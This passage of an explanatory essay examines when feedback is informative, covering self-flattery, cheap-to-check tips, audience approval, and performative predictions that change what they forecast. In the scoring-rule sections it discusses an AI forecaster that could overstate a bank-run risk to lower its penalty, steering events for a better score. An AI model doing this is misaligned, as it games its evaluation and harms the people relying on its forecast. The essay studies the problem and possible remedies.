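Replication Index, a blog that scrutinises psychological research, calls this evidence itself illusory because people often rate both themselves and their own well-being, so anyone who tends to give flattering answers will score highly on both. The blog describes a study in which the link was strong when participants rated their own well-being but hard to find when people close to them rated it. This is a serious problem, though the results over time are harder to dismiss. A lasting habit of giving flattering answers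 might still explain some of them.

The benefit of an illusion about one's ability may come entirely from having a high opinion of oneself. Suppose two people both rate their ability at 8 out of 10, when one is an 8 and the other is a 5. If they are equally cheerful, the second person's error adds nothing. An accurate source would then serve the first person as well as a flatterer would. The case for flattery rests entirely on people like the second, who also have the most to lose by entering competitions they won't win.

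Optimism seems to help people persist but doesn't necessarily improve their performance as much as people expect, according to Elizabeth Tenney, who studied the subject with Jennifer Logg and Don Moore. The University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business quotes her conclusion.

### Tips that are cheap to check

Suppose another reviewer, Lou, never predicts whether a draft will win. He reads the budget and points to lines that might contain a mistake, and he is usually wrong. Let c be the cost of checking a line, b the benefit of fixing a real mistake, and h the share of Lou's tips that turn out to be right. A tip is worth h × b − c on average, so following it up pays when:

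h > c / b

If checking a line costs $50 and fixing a mistake is worth $1,000, Lou's tips are worth checking only if he is right more than 5% of the time. If he is right 10% of the time, each tip is worth an average of $100 − $50 = $50, even though nine out of ten are false alarms. If checking cost $200, he would have to be right more than 20% of the time, and checking his tips at the 10% rate would lose an average of $100 each.

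Lou is wrong about 90% of the lines he flags, but he isn't an exception to the first claim, because his flags still track where mistakes are more likely. Suppose 2% of all budget lines contain a mistake. Checking a random line then loses $30 on average, but a line that Lou flags is five times as likely to be wrong, which makes his tips useful. If he flagged every line, his hit rate would fall to 2% and his tips would be worthless. His record looks bad only if we read "this might be wrong" as "this is wrong", or if we ask whether his comments predict who wins. They might not, since he could flag just as many lines in good drafts as in bad ones.

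A real exception arises only when someone has overlooked something. Suppose 8% of lines contain a mistake, but the applicant has never thought to check her budget. Any line is now worth checking, because the average gain is $80 − $50 = $30. A reviewer who flagged lines at random would help her, even though his signals wouldn't track anything. A defender of the first claim could fairly reply that a checklist would help her just as much, and that the information comes from the check. But the reviewer would still be useful, because she wouldn't have checked without his tip.

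Everything here depends on the check being reliable. Suppose that when a line is correct, the applicant is talked into "fixing" it one time in ten, and that each bad fix costs $1,000. With Lou's 10% hit rate, a tip is then worth:

100 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = −$40

Lou's tips go from helping the applicant to hurting her because she sometimes confirms a mistake that isn't there. This shouldn't happen often with a budget, since arithmetic is easy to check. It's much more likely with a comment such as "the theory section undermines your main argument", where a plausible explanation can persuade her to change something that was fine. Checks that take little effort make a poor source safe only if the person checking can tell a good reason from a bad one.

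### When approval is the outcome

A comedian tries out jokes in a small club to find out which ones make people laugh. The audience's laughter is useful to her because she wants to make people laugh, even though the audience isn't assessing whether her jokes are true or good for society. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that feedback is useful only if it tracks some fact beyond people's reactions.

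But the first claim doesn't say which outcome a signal has to track. As with the grant panel, whose decision is an opinion to the government and an outcome to the applicant, that depends on the user. Tonight's laughter is the outcome for tonight's show and a signal about the tour. Suppose she tries 40 jokes:

| Reaction in the club | Jokes | Big laugh on tour | Admired by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
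| Big laugh | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Small laugh | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The club's laughter tracks the tour's laughter well, since 80% of the jokes that did well in the club also do well on tour, compared with 20% of the others. It doesn't track the critics' opinions at all, so the comedian should listen to the club if she wants a successful tour but ask someone else if she wants a prize from the critics.

Strangers in a club show approval by laughing, but unlike Cleo, they aren't trying to win the comedian's approval in return. If she fills the room with friends, they may laugh at everything. She would then learn nothing about how strangers would react, although the laughter would sound much the same.

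The first claim has content if the user names the outcome before she looks at the record, as in any fair check of a source. If she could choose the outcome afterwards, the claim might be empty, because almost any signal correlates with something. A horoscope column, for example, tracks its writer's mood.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A doctor has 100 patients. Half have a 60% chance of a disease and half have a 10% chance. She warns the first group, who take a treatment that lowers their chance to 10%. Five people in each group then fall ill, so her warnings show no relationship to the outcomes. But without her warnings, 35 people would have fallen ill instead of 10.

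*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses a medical forecast of this sort as an example of a prediction meant to influence events. The doctor's warnings don't meet the condition in the first claim as stated, because the chances of the outcome that actually occurs are the same whichever signal she gives. The warnings do track what would have happened without treatment, which a patient needs to know when deciding whether to be treated. We can keep the claim by requiring the chances of the outcome to differ between signals under *at least one of the acts open to the user*. Checking this would require records of untreated patients, and a good doctor tries not to leave patients untreated.

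That repair doesn't work for a teacher who tells all 30 pupils in her class, "You will pass." If fewer of them give up as a result, and the chance of passing rises from 60% to 70%, we would expect three more pupils to pass. She says the same thing to everybody, so her words don't track anything, and the benefit comes entirely from their effect on the pupils.

### Several forecasts that would each come true

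The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for predictions that can change the reality they describe. The change can make the predictions false, as with the doctor's warnings, or help them come true. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, a self-fulfilling forecast makes an event more likely because people see the forecast and change their behaviour. This is more probable when there is no strong rival signal, such as opinion polls in an election. A forecast can also defeat itself, for example if it convinces a candidate's supporters that she is certain to win and they stay at home.

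Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability r, the chance of a run becomes:

f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

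A forecast r is accurate if f(r) = r, which makes r a *fixed point* of f. Here that happens when one of the brackets is zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. If the newspaper publishes 30%, the chance of a run is about 25%. Nobody can give a "real" probability of a run without knowing which forecast is published.

Calibration doesn't distinguish between the three forecasts. A newspaper that gives many such banks a 90% chance of a run will be perfectly calibrated, and so will one that gives them a 10% chance, but the first will have nine times as many bank runs, which is terrible for depositors.

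### Why proper scoring stops working

Ordinary proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). To see what happens without it, let q be the chance of a run once the newspaper has published r. The expected Brier penalty is:

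(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Previously, the forecaster couldn't affect the second term. Now q depends on r, so she can reduce her penalty by making the event more predictable. For the bank, the figures are:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% gets the lowest penalty. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore overstate the danger and almost guarantee a bank run, when she could have said 10% and been right.

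The problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose the grant panel now sees Ana's ratings, and each percentage point she adds to a rating raises the draft's chance by a fifth of a point. For a draft in the good group, 70% is the only accurate rating. If she says 77%, the draft's chance rises to about 71%, and her expected penalty falls from 0.210 to 0.207. For a draft in the bad group, she does best by saying 0%, which lowers its chance from 10% to 8%.

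As before, a small exaggeration reduces her accuracy very little. The gain in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration, so at first it is larger than the loss in accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at an extreme. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In Ana's case, that is 0.2 × 27 points, or about 5 points.

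To find out how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. If we treat the five probabilities as coordinates, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true chances averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These were toy models in which the influence was random and often strong, so we can't infer from them how large the errors are for real forecasters.

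### Attempts to repair the score

For yes-or-no events, other proper rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to an accurate one if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error entirely.

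Such a rule also wouldn't stop the forecaster from steering the outcome. Among the accurate forecasts, the lowest or the highest always scores best, because events are easier to predict when their probability is closer to 0% or 100%. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is either 10% or 90%, and the score doesn't take into account which is better for depositors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

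Another approach is to stop the forecaster from counting her own influence as an advantage. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each new forecast is the frequency of runs that followed the previous one. If it starts at 30%, it will publish 25% next and drift towards 10%, while if it starts at 70%, it will drift towards 90%. Both sequences end in an accurate forecast, and nobody has chosen that forecast to improve a score. But the starting point determines whether runs end up rare or common. A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to influence the outcome much, since the market's forecast then ends up close to an accurate one.

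The newspaper could also publish a set of values instead of choosing one, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes. The set shrinks to the usual single estimate when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. This is a more honest answer about the bank than any one number, but it may not be much help to a depositor deciding whether to take her money out.

### The first claim restated

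The teacher's and the newspaper's signals help or harm through what they cause, so we have to judge them by comparing what happens with and without the feedback. Comparing the signals with outcomes can't measure this effect. An institute that thinks Cleo's praise raises the win rate from 40% to 50% could test this, and check for harm, by giving her reviews to a random half of its applicants. It would need about 200 applicants in each half for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

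The first claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. A source is useful *as information* only if, given what the user already knows, its different signals indicate different probabilities of the outcome she cares about for at least one action she could take. A source that fails this condition can still be useful if it improves what people do.
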